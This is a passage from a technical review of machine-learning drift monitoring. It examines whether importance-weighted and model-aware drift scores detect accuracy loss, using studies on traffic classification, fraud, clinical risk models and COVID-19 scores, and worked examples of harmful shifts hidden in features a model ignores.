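Suppose the true outcome is x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus noise, while the model still predicts 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂:

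| Shift | Change in prediction | Change in true outcome | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), used by the model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, −0.6), unused by the model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A monitor that follows the model's direction raises an alarm for the first shift, although the errors stay the same. It misses the second, which makes the average prediction too low by 0.5. A monitor that follows the outcome's direction responds to both shifts. That suits a factory, which needs to know when its product has changed even if the quality forecast is still accurate. For someone who wants to know whether the model has got worse, the relevant direction is the difference between the true weights and the model's, here (0.4, −0.3), which points the same way as the second shift and is half as long.

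### What the discarded directions contain

Out-of-distribution detectors, which look for single inputs unlike the training data, give a reason to keep the unused directions in a drift measure. Null-space analysis splits a network's last hidden activations into a part that affects the class scores and a part that the final layer's weights map to zero. With 768 activations and three classes, the second part spans at least 765 dimensions. An unfamiliar image can get ordinary class scores and still have an unusually large second part, because the scores don't depend on it.

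ViM (virtual-logit matching), a method from 2022, uses a slightly different remainder. It finds the main directions in which the training activations vary and measures how far a new input's activations lie outside them. It then rescales this distance to the size of a typical class score and adds it as the score of an extra, "virtual" class. A higher probability for that class indicates a less familiar input. ViM combines activations and class scores because some unfamiliar inputs stand out in only one of the two.

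DriftLens discards the same kind of remainder when it keeps only the 150 directions with the most variation. Directions with little variation can be the most sensitive to a shift. A shift of 0.3 is hard to notice where the standard deviation is 3, but it is three standard deviations where the standard deviation is 0.1. Researchers disagree about which directions to keep. Sethi and Kantardzic cite one study that recommends monitoring the principal components with the lowest 10% of eigenvalues, and another that finds those with large eigenvalues more useful.

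*Representation Evaluation Block-based Teacher-Student Network for the Industrial Quality-relevant Performance Modeling* (2021) illustrates the risk of monitoring the wrong subspace. In one simulated fault, quality changed while the part of the data that describes the general state of the process stayed normal. Methods that monitored only that part could not detect the fault, but the paper's neural-network monitor, which also has a subspace for quality, detected it most of the time.

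A signal in the unused directions still doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate. In the two-feature example, a monitor of the unused direction would raise the same alarm for the shift (0.8, −0.6) whether the true weights were 0.6 and 0.8 or 1 and 0.5, but the shift would be harmless only in the first case.

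## Does weighting by relevance track loss of accuracy?

A fair test of relevance weighting would apply a weighted and an unweighted drift score to the same shifts, some harmful and some harmless, and use labels to check which score rises when the model makes more errors. It would also set the thresholds so that both scores raise the same number of false alarms, since a score can detect more harm by raising more alarms. Existing tests tend to meet only some of these conditions. Several include few harmless shifts, or measure how strongly a score responds to drift without checking whether accuracy fell.

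### A year of network traffic

The most direct comparison comes from researchers in Prague who classify encrypted internet traffic by online service. In *MFWDD*, Jančička, Soukup and colleagues (2024) proposed an alarm based on the mean of the features' drift scores, weighted by importance. The printed formula has an extra division by the number of features, n. With Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances, which can't exceed 1, the result can't exceed 1/n, so a model with three or more features could never reach their example threshold of 0.5. The follow-up study, *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, drops the extra division.

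Jančička and colleagues used a year of TLS traffic and four weeks of QUIC traffic (both are encryption protocols) from an internet provider's backbone network. On the year-long data, retraining the classifier after each alarm kept it far more accurate than leaving it unchanged. This shows that retraining helps, but retraining on a fixed schedule might have worked as well.

The follow-up study compared weighted with unweighted scores on the year-long data. The researchers trained a classifier on the first week and compared each later day with the reference data, using a normalised Wasserstein distance for each feature. They left one copy of the classifier unchanged and retrained another after every alarm.

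| Classifier | Drift score | Alarms | Mean drift score | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | Unweighted | 335 | 0.086 | 0.546 |
| Never retrained | Weighted | 191 | 0.053 | 0.546 |
| Retrained after each alarm | Unweighted | 28 | 0.026 | 0.856 |
| Retrained after each alarm | Weighted | 33 | 0.029 | 0.857 |

*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* reports no significant improvement from weighting. The retrained classifier's F1 was 0.002 higher with weighting, after five more rounds of retraining.

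For the unchanged classifier, weighting cut the number of alarms by 43%, to 191, but many of the alarms it removed were probably correct. In March, a change in the network's monitoring infrastructure made the classifier much less accurate, and it didn't recover. With one comparison a day, at least 84 of the 275 days from April to December must have had no alarm.

The weighted scores were also lower on average, and the researchers appear to have used the same threshold for both kinds of score. Some of the reduction in alarms may therefore come from the change of scale. A fairer comparison would have lowered the threshold for the weighted score.

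The study says that weighted scores follow F1 more closely, but it gives no correlation. It also describes exceptions. Between May and July, the retrained classifier's F1 fell while the drift score barely changed. Every weekend the drift score rose, sometimes almost to the threshold, with little change in accuracy.

### Finding the features that do the damage

Even if weighting doesn't improve the timing of alarms, it might help engineers find the features responsible for a loss of accuracy. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, tested two simple ways of doing this without labels:

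- **Masked attribution** takes the SHAP values for a production case and sets them to zero for every feature that passes a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for no drift. It is a yes-or-no relative of the product in Fiddler's table, applied to one case at a time.
- **Attribution difference** is the absolute difference between the SHAP values of a production case and those of a similar reference case.

Both scores describe the prediction, so neither distinguishes a change that causes an error from one that corrects an error. Decker and colleagues propose a method that attributes the change in loss instead, called explanatory performance estimation (XPE):

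1. Match each production case with a reference case, choosing the pairs so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. This is a form of optimal transport.
2. Assume that the production case has the same label as its partner.
3. Start from the partner's feature values, change them to the production values one at a time, and record the model's loss after each change.
4. Average each feature's effect on the loss over all possible orders. The results are Shapley values, and they add up to the estimated change in loss.

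Take the earlier risk score, 5 + 0.1 × (debt ratio in %) − 0.5 × (years in current job). Suppose a reference applicant has a debt ratio of 40%, six years in the job and a true risk of 6. The matching production applicant has a debt ratio of 70% and ten years in the job. If the loss is the absolute error, XPE computes these values:

| Features with production values | Score | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
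| Neither | 6 | 0 |
| Debt ratio only | 9 | 3 |
| Job history only | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 7 | 1 |

Changing the debt ratio raises the loss by 3 if the job history still has its old value, but lowers it by 1 if the job history has already changed. Its contribution is the average, (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The job history contributes (2 − 2)/2 = 0. The attribution differences would be 3 and 2, although the loss has risen by only 1.

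The result depends on the assumption that partners share a label. If a pipeline fault has altered the record of an applicant whose true risk is still 6, XPE's answer is correct. But if the applicant really has more debt and a longer job history, and true risk follows the formula, the score of 7 is correct and there is no loss to explain. XPE gives the same answer in both cases because its inputs are the same.

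Decker and colleagues call a shift label-preserving if the label probabilities stay nearly the same when a case moves from its old feature values to its new ones. This definition suits dirty lenses and worn sensors, which change the data without changing what the data describe. Covariate shift instead assumes that the label probabilities for a given input stay the same. If the probability of any set of labels differs by at most ε between a case's old and new feature values, and the loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the estimated loss is off by at most 2ε, though checking ε requires labels.

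### Shifting features back

To test the three methods, Decker and colleagues trained small neural networks on four sets of images and altered the test images in eight ways, for example by adding fog, specks or a zigzag line. They then reset random groups of 64 pixels in each altered image to their estimated earlier values and used the true labels to measure how much the loss changed. A useful attribution should give the highest totals to the groups whose reset restores performance most. The table gives the average correlation between these totals and the changes in loss for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for chest X-rays, where the task is to detect pneumonia.

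| Method | Digits, zigzag | Digits, mean of all eight | X-rays, zigzag | X-rays, mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPE | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Masked attribution | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Attribution difference | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Combining drift with attribution tracked drops in accuracy only weakly on the digits and barely at all on the X-rays. A variant of XPE that needs no labels, because it uses the model's uncertainty in place of the loss, averaged 0.57 on the digits and 0.31 on the X-rays.

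This test does measure harm, but it favours XPE. It resets pixels to values from the same matching that XPE uses, so XPE calculates almost exactly what the test measures. Decker and colleagues also left out images whose loss hardly changed, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on harmless shifts. Because the test compares pixels within an image, a method could do well on it and still fail to tell a harmful week from a harmless one.

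In another test, they removed the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how much of the extra loss from the shift remained. On the digits, 37% remained with XPE, while the extra loss roughly doubled with masked attribution and attribution difference. On the X-rays, 96% remained even with XPE, so identifying the damaging pixels did not lead to a fix.

They also trained a spoken-digit classifier only on men's voices. As the share of women in the test data rose, XPE assigned more of the harm to the frequencies that distinguish men's voices from women's, while the two simpler methods did not. This experiment also tests whether a method finds the right features, not whether its total rises with the error rate.

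Results were much weaker for tables, the usual kind of data in lending. Decker and colleagues trained XGBoost and a small neural network on each of four data sets and used 500 test cases per data set. They deleted a quarter of the values in one randomly chosen column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and compared the column's attribution with the actual change in loss for each case. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.06 for masked attribution and from −0.13 to 0.10 for attribution difference. XPE did better than both in all eight settings, but in six its correlation was 0.09 or less, which chance alone could produce with 500 cases.

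### When attributions stay the same

*FMMO* tests whether attributions change when a model gets worse. The study used two tree-based models, a random forest and XGBoost, on five data sets. It added noise to the test inputs and left the labels unchanged. One kind of noise was Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other multiplied values by random factors between 1.5 and 3.5 and then shifted them up or down. Two more settings, for a total of 22, used no artificial noise and instead tested models trained on US consumer spending from 2017–2019 on data from 2020.

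In each setting, the study ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value before and after the shift. It concludes that these rankings often stay stable while performance falls. In two settings, the top five features stayed in the same order even though AUROC fell. The AUROC of XGBoost on the spending data fell from 0.854 to 0.795 with the second kind of noise, and the AUROC of the random forest on synthetic data fell from 0.947 to 0.846 with Gaussian noise.

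In many other settings, the rankings were stable because the model had hardly got worse. For example, Gaussian noise left the random forest's AUROC on German credit data at 0.757, and the top five features didn't change. The AUROC fell by more than 0.025 in 11 settings and by less than 0.015 in the other 11, with none in between, so we can count how often each warning sign appeared in each group:

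| Warning sign | Larger fall in AUROC (11 settings) | Little or no fall (11 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the SHAP top five | 9 | 4 |
| Change in the surrogate tree's top five | 11 | 11 |
| Combined alarm | 11 | 11 |

By this count, a change in the SHAP top five was the only sign that helped separate the two groups. The surrogate is a single decision tree, refitted after each shift. Its top five changed in every setting, including the one where the AUROC stayed the same. *FMMO* recommends the surrogate because it responds to drift so reliably, but some of these changes may have nothing to do with drift, since single trees can vary a lot from sample to sample.

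The combined alarm goes off if the SHAP ranking, the surrogate tree, a drift detector or an estimate of performance gives a warning. It went off in all 22 settings, so the experiment can't show whether it stays off when it should. *FMMO* acknowledges that it focused on detecting true problems and still needs to test for false alarms.

The count is only modest evidence in favour of SHAP rankings, because the 22 settings reuse a few data sets and the second kind of noise is deliberately severe. The top five is also a crude summary. In the two missed cases, the top ten did change, losing two features on the spending data and one on the synthetic data. A monitor that compared the sizes or full distributions of the attributions might have detected more.

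*FMMO* calls its noise covariate drift, but noise in the inputs also weakens their link with the labels. If some people recorded as 60 years old are really 30, a recorded age of 60 predicts the label less reliably. The noise is closer to the sensor faults that Decker and colleagues have in mind.

In the two missed cases, at least part of the harm came through features the models used, and the rankings failed to show it. The models and labels were the same before and after, so the AUROC could fall only if the predictions changed, and noise in a feature that has no effect on the predictions can't change them.

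### False positives on COMPAS

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so it can stay the same while decisions at a fixed threshold get much worse. *FMMO* gives an example from COMPAS, a set of records about US criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. After strong noise in the age and race features, a random forest wrongly flagged far more people:

| Group | False positive rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
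|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.8% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Privileged | 10.2% | 36.2% | 68.0% | 63.6% |

According to *FMMO*, age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after, so an auditor relying on those rankings would have missed the harm. The study describes the harm as falling disproportionately on the protected group, and the gap between the groups did widen, from 27.7 to 34.2 percentage points. But the ratio between the two rates shrank, because the privileged group's rate more than tripled while the protected group's less than doubled.

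Monitoring prediction drift would probably have revealed this failure. Accuracy in the protected group fell by only 4 points while the false positive rate rose by 33, so the model must also have flagged many more people who did reoffend. If half the group reoffended, the share flagged rose by about 28 percentage points. But *FMMO* doesn't directly check for such a rise. It says that its framework addresses harm to particular groups, yet it calculated the false positive rates afterwards, using labels that a live monitor wouldn't have.

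This example doesn't involve an ignored feature either. Age ranked outside the top five, but false positive rates can't change unless predictions do, so the model must have used at least one of the features with added noise.

### A fraud detector in decline

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi tracked an isolation forest as real data drifted. This type of model scores a case as more unusual when fewer random splits are needed to separate it from the rest. Ozechi trained it without fraud labels on the earliest 60% of about 590,000 card transactions and divided the remainder into four consecutive periods.

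Between the first and last of these periods, F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model finds rare cases across all thresholds, fell by 46%. Meanwhile, the ranking of features by attribution stayed similar, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring periods. The top five features' share of the total attribution fell from 18% to 17%.

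Fraud also fell from 4.32% of transactions to 3.75%, which can lower both performance measures even if the detector is as good as before. But for a detector that guessed at random, this drop would reduce the area under the curve by only 13%, so it probably explains only part of the decline.

The number of drifting features did not track performance either. Performance fell most between the second and third periods, when the share of features with significant drift dropped from 70% to 61%, although the largest single drift grew.

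A random forest trained on fraud labels showed no significant loss of AUROC over the same four periods. Ozechi judged the two models by different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the idea that the same drift can harm one model more than another. The attributions barely reflected that harm, though a correlation of about 0.8 is hard to interpret without a figure for a period when performance held steady. Ozechi studied one data set and one detector, and didn't calculate importance-weighted drift.

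### Evidence from patient data

Clinical studies show why someone might want to weight drift by relevance, though none of the three here compares weighted and unweighted scores. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* examined a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission to hospital. In the first wave of COVID-19, far fewer people walked in and a much larger share of patients needed admission, but the model's AUROC fell only from 0.856 to 0.83.

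In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) simulated changes in the data from glucose sensors worn by people with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicts whether blood glucose will fall dangerously low within an hour. They measured drift as the unweighted average of the Jensen–Shannon divergence over 29 features. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

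| Change | Mean drift | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients use the sensor 10–20% of the time | 0.053 | Little change |
| Patients' glucose varies a lot | 0.042 | Better at finding dangerous lows |
| Every reading is 20 mg/dL too high | 0.020 | Misses many more dangerous lows |

The smallest drift did the most harm, and correcting for sample size doesn't change the order. The model depends mainly on the latest reading and how fast it is changing. Low sensor use mostly affects averages over the past week, which matter less, whereas a faulty offset changes the latest reading and makes a dangerously low value look safe. Weighting by importance would probably have narrowed the gap between the two drift scores and might have reversed their order, but Leung and colleagues didn't calculate a weighted score.

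In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used real outcomes for 7.2 million US veterans to evaluate a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the algorithm's precision fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020.

To find the cause, the researchers plotted how far each input had shifted against its effect in the original model, much as DataRobot plots drift against importance. They flagged inputs with a large shift, a strong effect or both, including hospital admissions, office visits and some laboratory results. Then they retrained the model on the 2016 data without the flagged inputs. If those inputs had caused the decline, removing them should have reduced it, but the decline was no smaller on any of the six performance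 measures. This isn't conclusive, because other inputs may carry much of the same information.

The published figures suggest a simpler explanation. The share of veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. The top tenth of scores contained about 48% of these veterans in both years, so the model ranked patients about as well as before. The precision in that group is

0.484 × 3.76% / 10% = 18.2%

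with the old outcome rate, and

0.484 × 2.97% / 10% = 14.4%

with the new one. The lower outcome rate therefore accounts for nearly all of the lost precision. The model's average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, even though the actual rate had fallen by a fifth. The relationship between the model's inputs and the outcome had changed, and a weighted input-drift score doesn't measure that.

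## How can a harmful change hide in features the model ignores?

A model-aware drift measure gives no weight to a feature that doesn't affect the model's predictions. If the outcome depends on that feature, the measure can stay at zero while the model fails. Taly and Sato give an extreme example with two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The label is x₁ exclusive-or x₂, so it is 1 when exactly one of the features is 1. The model uses x₁ as its prediction. In training x₂ is always 0, and in production it is always 1.

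| Data | x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Production | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Production | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two rows for each data set are equally common, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. But x₁ is 1 half the time in both data sets, so the distributions of the predictions and of the attributions of x₁ don't change. The attribution of x₂ is always zero. A monitor that checked x₂ on its own would measure a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 1.

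Taly and Sato also describe the opposite error. If production contained only cases with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the predictions would go from half ones to all ones, but accuracy would still be 100%.

### A hospital that admits frailer patients

The same thing can happen less dramatically. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will die within a month. Half of them arrive with low blood oxygen (x₁), and 10% come from nursing homes (x₂). The two features are independent. The true risks are:

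| | From home | From a nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| Normal oxygen | 5% | 35% |
| Low oxygen | 20% | 50% |

The model uses only oxygen. Among patients with normal oxygen, the average risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%. Among those with low oxygen, it is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%. The model predicts these two figures, and both are correct on average.

Then the share of patients from nursing homes rises to 50% in both oxygen groups. The true average risks become 20% and 35%, while the model still predicts 8% and 23%. For every 1,000 patients, it predicts 155 deaths, but 275 occur.

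The PSI of the nursing-home feature is

(0.5 − 0.1) · ln(0.5/0.1) + (0.5 − 0.9) · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.88,

more than three times the banking cut-off for a substantial change. Every model-aware measure is zero, apart from sampling noise. Half of the patients still get a prediction of 8% and half get 23%, so there is no prediction drift. The nursing-home feature has an importance of zero, so its weighted drift is zero too. Its SHAP values are always zero, and those of the oxygen feature are still 7.5 percentage points above or below the average. There is no movement along the only direction that affects the output.

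The model still ranks patients sensibly, because those with low oxygen remain 15 percentage points more likely to die. Its AUROC falls only from 0.64 to 0.59. But its predicted risks no longer match the actual risks, so it is poorly calibrated. If doctors closely monitor everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they will monitor only patients with low oxygen, even though the other half of patients now have an average risk of 20%.

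Prediction drift gives no warning here only because the two features are independent. If nursing-home patients were more likely to have low oxygen, more patients would get the higher prediction. Prediction drift would then give some warning, but it would still understate the rise in risk.

### Why the average risk changes

Let u be the features that the model uses and v the ones that it ignores. The risk given u is an average over the ignored features:

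P(y = 1 | u) = Σᵥ P(y = 1 | u, v) · P(v | u).

Under covariate shift, the risk given all the features stays the same. But the weights P(v | u), the mix of ignored features among cases that look identical to the model, can change. If p and q are these weights in the reference and production data, the risk given u changes by

Σᵥ (q(v | u) − p(v | u)) · P(y = 1 | u, v).

For patients with normal oxygen, this is (0.5 − 0.9) × 5% + (0.5 − 0.1) × 35% = 12 percentage points.

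The change is zero if the mix stays the same, or if v carries no information about the label beyond what u carries. *Patterns of External Validity* (Steyerberg, 2019), on the website of the textbook *Clinical Prediction Models*, uses simulated patients to illustrate how such differences affect clinical models. In its simulations, a missing predictor had no impact when its distribution was the same in the new patients. Selecting more or less severe cases by that predictor led to miscalibration. Selecting a more or less varied group by it had only a minor impact, probably because the predictor's average hardly changed.

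Whether a change counts as covariate shift therefore depends on which features one includes. The hospital's change is a covariate shift if the features are oxygen and nursing-home residence, but with oxygen alone, the relationship between input and label has changed. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives a similar example, in which developers train a model on the general population to predict heart disease from features such as obesity, then test it on recent smokers at a rehabilitation centre. The risk of heart disease given obesity is different among these smokers. If smoking is the only unmeasured variable that differs between the two groups, the risk given both obesity and smoking is the same in each.

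Cai and colleagues created such a case with real census data. They left education out of a model that predicts whether someone has a job, trained the model in West Virginia and tested it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Their method attributed much of the loss to a change in the link between the remaining features and employment. When they added education and retrained the model in West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Correcting the shift may not explain all of the nine-point gain, since Cai and colleagues note that education also made the model more accurate overall.

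### The same silence in a harmless case

In an experiment by Mougan and colleagues, the label is x₁ · x₂ plus noise, and a third feature, x₃, is unrelated to the label. They added 1 to x₃ in each of 50,000 new cases. A test on x₃ detected the shift, while the predictions, SHAP values and performance stayed the same. They count a monitoring method as successful here if it raises no alarm.

Both judgements depend on x₃ being unrelated to the label. Suppose the label were x₁ · x₂ + x₃ plus noise, and the model still left out x₃. The shift would then make the predictions too low by 1 on average, but every drift measure would give the same result as before. Reference labels could distinguish the two cases because x₃ varied in the reference data, but they couldn't in the exclusive-or example, where x₂ was always 0 in training.

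### Why a model ignores useful information

A feature that hardly varies in the training data contributes little to accuracy there, however strongly it affects the outcome. In the hospital example, coming from a nursing home adds 30 percentage points to a patient's risk. If s is the share of such patients, adding the feature to a correctly calibrated model lowers its mean squared error by

0.3² · s(1 − s).

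| Share from nursing homes | Gain from using the feature |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.0081 |
| 50% | 0.0225 |

At 1%, developers might reasonably drop the feature to keep the model simple. At 50%, it is worth 25 times as much. At 10%, it is worth more than the oxygen feature, so a good learning algorithm with enough data would probably have used it. In that case, the model must lack it for another reason.

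One possible reason is redundancy. In the Google model that lost feature F1, features F4 and F6 must have carried much of the same information, because they could replace it after retraining. The old model didn't need them much while F1 was working.

Redundancy becomes dangerous when a model uses a stand-in for the feature that determines the label. Suppose two binary features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in training, each is 1 half the time, and the label equals x₂. A model that uses only x₁ is always right. If the two features become independent in production but are still 1 half the time, its accuracy drops to 50%. Each feature's distribution stays the same, so even an unweighted monitor that checks features one at a time misses the change.

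Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients to prevent overfitting, can also make a model rely less on useful features. A common version adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the training loss. A feature with coefficient b and standard deviation σ typically moves the prediction by bσ, so moving it by e requires a coefficient of e/σ and adds a penalty of e²/σ². A feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore adds 100 times the penalty of one with a standard deviation of 1 for the same effect.

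*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for combinations of features. Rescaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1 doesn't fully solve the problem, because some combinations of correlated features still vary more than others.

In a simulation by Holstege and colleagues, one feature almost perfectly separated two classes. Another had five times the scale but matched the label in only 90% of the training cases. Logistic regression relied too much on the larger feature and did poorly on test data in which that feature matched the label only half the time. The researchers then transformed the data so that all directions had the same variance. When there were fewer noise features than training cases, accuracy on the test data became nearly perfect. This supports their explanation, although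 they deliberately gave the misleading feature the larger scale.

Finally, developers leave some features out on purpose, perhaps to protect privacy, comply with a law or avoid the cost of collecting the data. Some keep only features that cause the outcome, because causal relationships should also hold in new places. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Nastl and Hardt that tested this idea on 16 data sets. Models that used all the features did better than models restricted to causal ones, on both familiar and new data. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden variables, since a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still stand in for a cause that nobody recorded.

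### Features that no monitor checks

An ignored feature is a recorded feature that the model either never receives or receives but doesn't use. A change in an unrecorded variable can do the same harm, but the options for monitoring it are different.

| Kind of feature | Example | Can a monitor compare its distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored input | A column that a tree-based model never splits on | Yes, and an unweighted monitor usually does |
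| Logged feature that is not an input | Nursing-home residence, if only the admissions office records it | Yes, but someone must add it to the monitor |
| Unrecorded variable | Smoking, if nobody asks about it | No |

Many tools track only the model's inputs, so a logged feature outside the model can drift without appearing on any chart.

Reddy and colleagues list limits on data collection, privacy rules and measurement errors among the reasons relevant variables go unrecorded. If an unrecorded variable also affects recorded features, a shift in its distribution can shift theirs too, and a monitor may raise an alarm without revealing the cause.

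Such a variable can also distort what a model learns about the features it does use. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome depends on one recorded feature and one hidden variable whose average differs between environments. Within each environment, the outcome rises with the recorded feature, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave that feature a negative coefficient, a case of Simpson's paradox. A model-aware monitor would weight the feature heavily, even though the model's response to it has the wrong sign.

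### What a neural network computes but barely uses

A neural network can largely ignore a useful property of an image even when a hidden layer represents it, because the final layer may give it little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied this with Waterbirds, a set of artificial images that combine photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, so a network can do well by relying on the background.

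They trained one network on these images and another on images in which the bird and background always matched. They then tested both on the usual mixture of birds and backgrounds, and on birds against plain grey. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Training images with matching backgrounds | Usual backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
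| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Both networks could recognise the birds, but a conflicting background often changed their predictions.

To use this knowledge, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with one trained on a small data set in which each combination of label and misleading cue was equally common. They left the rest of the network unchanged. The next table shows the results on Waterbirds and three other data sets. The mean accuracies weight each group by its share of the original training data.

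| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before → after | Mean, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Accuracy on the worst group improved in every task, while mean accuracy fell. The misleading cue helped with the original mix of cases, so a developer who looked only at average test accuracy would have kept the old last layer.

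Suppose a network relies only on the background. Half of its images show water, and the background matches the bird 95% of the time. If that rate falls to 50%, so does accuracy, but the network still predicts "waterbird" for half of the images. A monitor that tracks only the directions used by the last layer would miss the change. The hidden activations could reveal it, because they also represent the bird.

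However, the hidden layer may not represent the useful information well enough. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with an easy digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder object below. When both halves always agreed with the label in training, the networks followed the top half and scored 0% in the worst group of test images, where the halves conflicted. With a balanced data set, the researchers could still recover the lower object accurately from the activations if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. This didn't work well when the lower half was a photograph of a car or truck.

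Later studies narrow the claim. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the method works mainly because the retraining data are better balanced across groups. It brought no improvement when the retraining data had the same balance as the original training data, so retraining on more of the same data won't correct the network. The retraining data must include enough labelled cases in which the usual cue is misleading, and in production those labels may arrive late. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also examined medical data and found that retrained models could still depend on misleading cues.

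Such cues also occur in practice. Kirichenko and colleagues cite pneumonia-detection networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease.

### COVID-19 risk scores

It is hard to find a case where someone has traced a live model's failure to a feature it ignored, and the COMPAS example isn't one. The 4C Mortality Score comes closer. It estimates a hospital patient's risk of dying from COVID-19 using eight facts, including age, oxygen saturation and two blood results. It has no input for treatment, vaccination or the variant of the virus.

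Valderrama-Beltrán, Cuervo-Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality*, tested it on 7,973 patients at seven Colombian hospitals. They compared patients from before and after July 2020, when corticosteroids became part of routine treatment. The score's ability to rank patients hardly changed, but its calibration got worse. Once an effective treatment was available, it overestimated the risk of death, especially for high-risk patients. This fits the general rule, with treatment as the ignored variable. But the pandemic changed in other ways over the same period, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of steroids.

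The gap was larger in New Zealand in early 2022. In *Evaluation of risk prediction scores for adults hospitalized with COVID-19*, Maze, Williman and colleagues (2024) studied 2,319 patients, 79% of whom had received at least two vaccine doses. The 4C score predicted that 15.5% would die, but only 6.3% did. It still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.87.

Adding vaccination, seemingly the obvious missing feature, did not improve the model's fit (p = 0.76). Vaccines could still have had an effect that this test missed, since most of the patients had received them and the study included only people ill enough to be in hospital. The Omicron variant had not emerged when researchers developed the score. Like x₂ in the exclusive-or example, it was absent from the original data and nearly universal in the new data, so neither data set alone could reveal its effect. Maze and colleagues also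 mention better treatments and different thresholds for hospital admission as possible reasons for the lower death rate.

Neither study calculated drift measures. The New Zealand patients also came to hospital earlier in their illness than patients in 2020, so a monitor might well have flagged the inputs. The two studies show how calibration can fail while ranking stays accurate, but not that a monitor missed the failure.

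*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, uses the term level drift for a change in overall risk that leaves the predictors' relative weights about right. In structural drift, the weights become wrong. The Silesian model showed level drift, overestimating deaths in the last fifth of the period while still ranking patients about as well as before. A change in ignored features can cause either kind. The hospital example is close to level drift because risk rises by 12 percentage points in both oxygen groups, whereas in the exclusive-or example the ranking reverses.

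### Getting worse or missing an improvement

A change involving an ignored feature can make the existing model worse, make a better model possible, or do both, as in the hospital example. The next table gives the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities for the existing model and two alternatives with correct probabilities.

| Model | 10% from nursing homes | 50% from nursing homes |
|---|---|---|
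| Existing model | 0.125 | 0.208 |
| Oxygen only, with correct probabilities | 0.125 | 0.194 |
| Both features, with correct probabilities | 0.117 | 0.171 |

The existing model's error rises by 0.083. The error of the best model with both features also rises, by 0.054, because more patients now have a risk near 50%, which makes their outcomes harder to predict. Half of the remaining 0.029 comes from the existing model's predictions now being too low. The other half arises because the nursing-home feature varies more than before, so the model loses more accuracy by ignoring it.

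Calibration can also get worse while expected loss falls. Suppose developers had trained the oxygen model when half of the patients came from nursing homes, so it predicts 20% and 35%. If that share then drops to 10%, both predictions are 12 percentage points higher than the actual death rates. Yet the mean squared error falls from 0.194 to 0.140, because more patients now survive, which makes outcomes easier to predict. This isn't a harmful shift under the definition based on expected loss, but doctors who rely on the predicted risks would treat some patients unnecessarily. The overestimates for COVID-19 patients could have the same effect.

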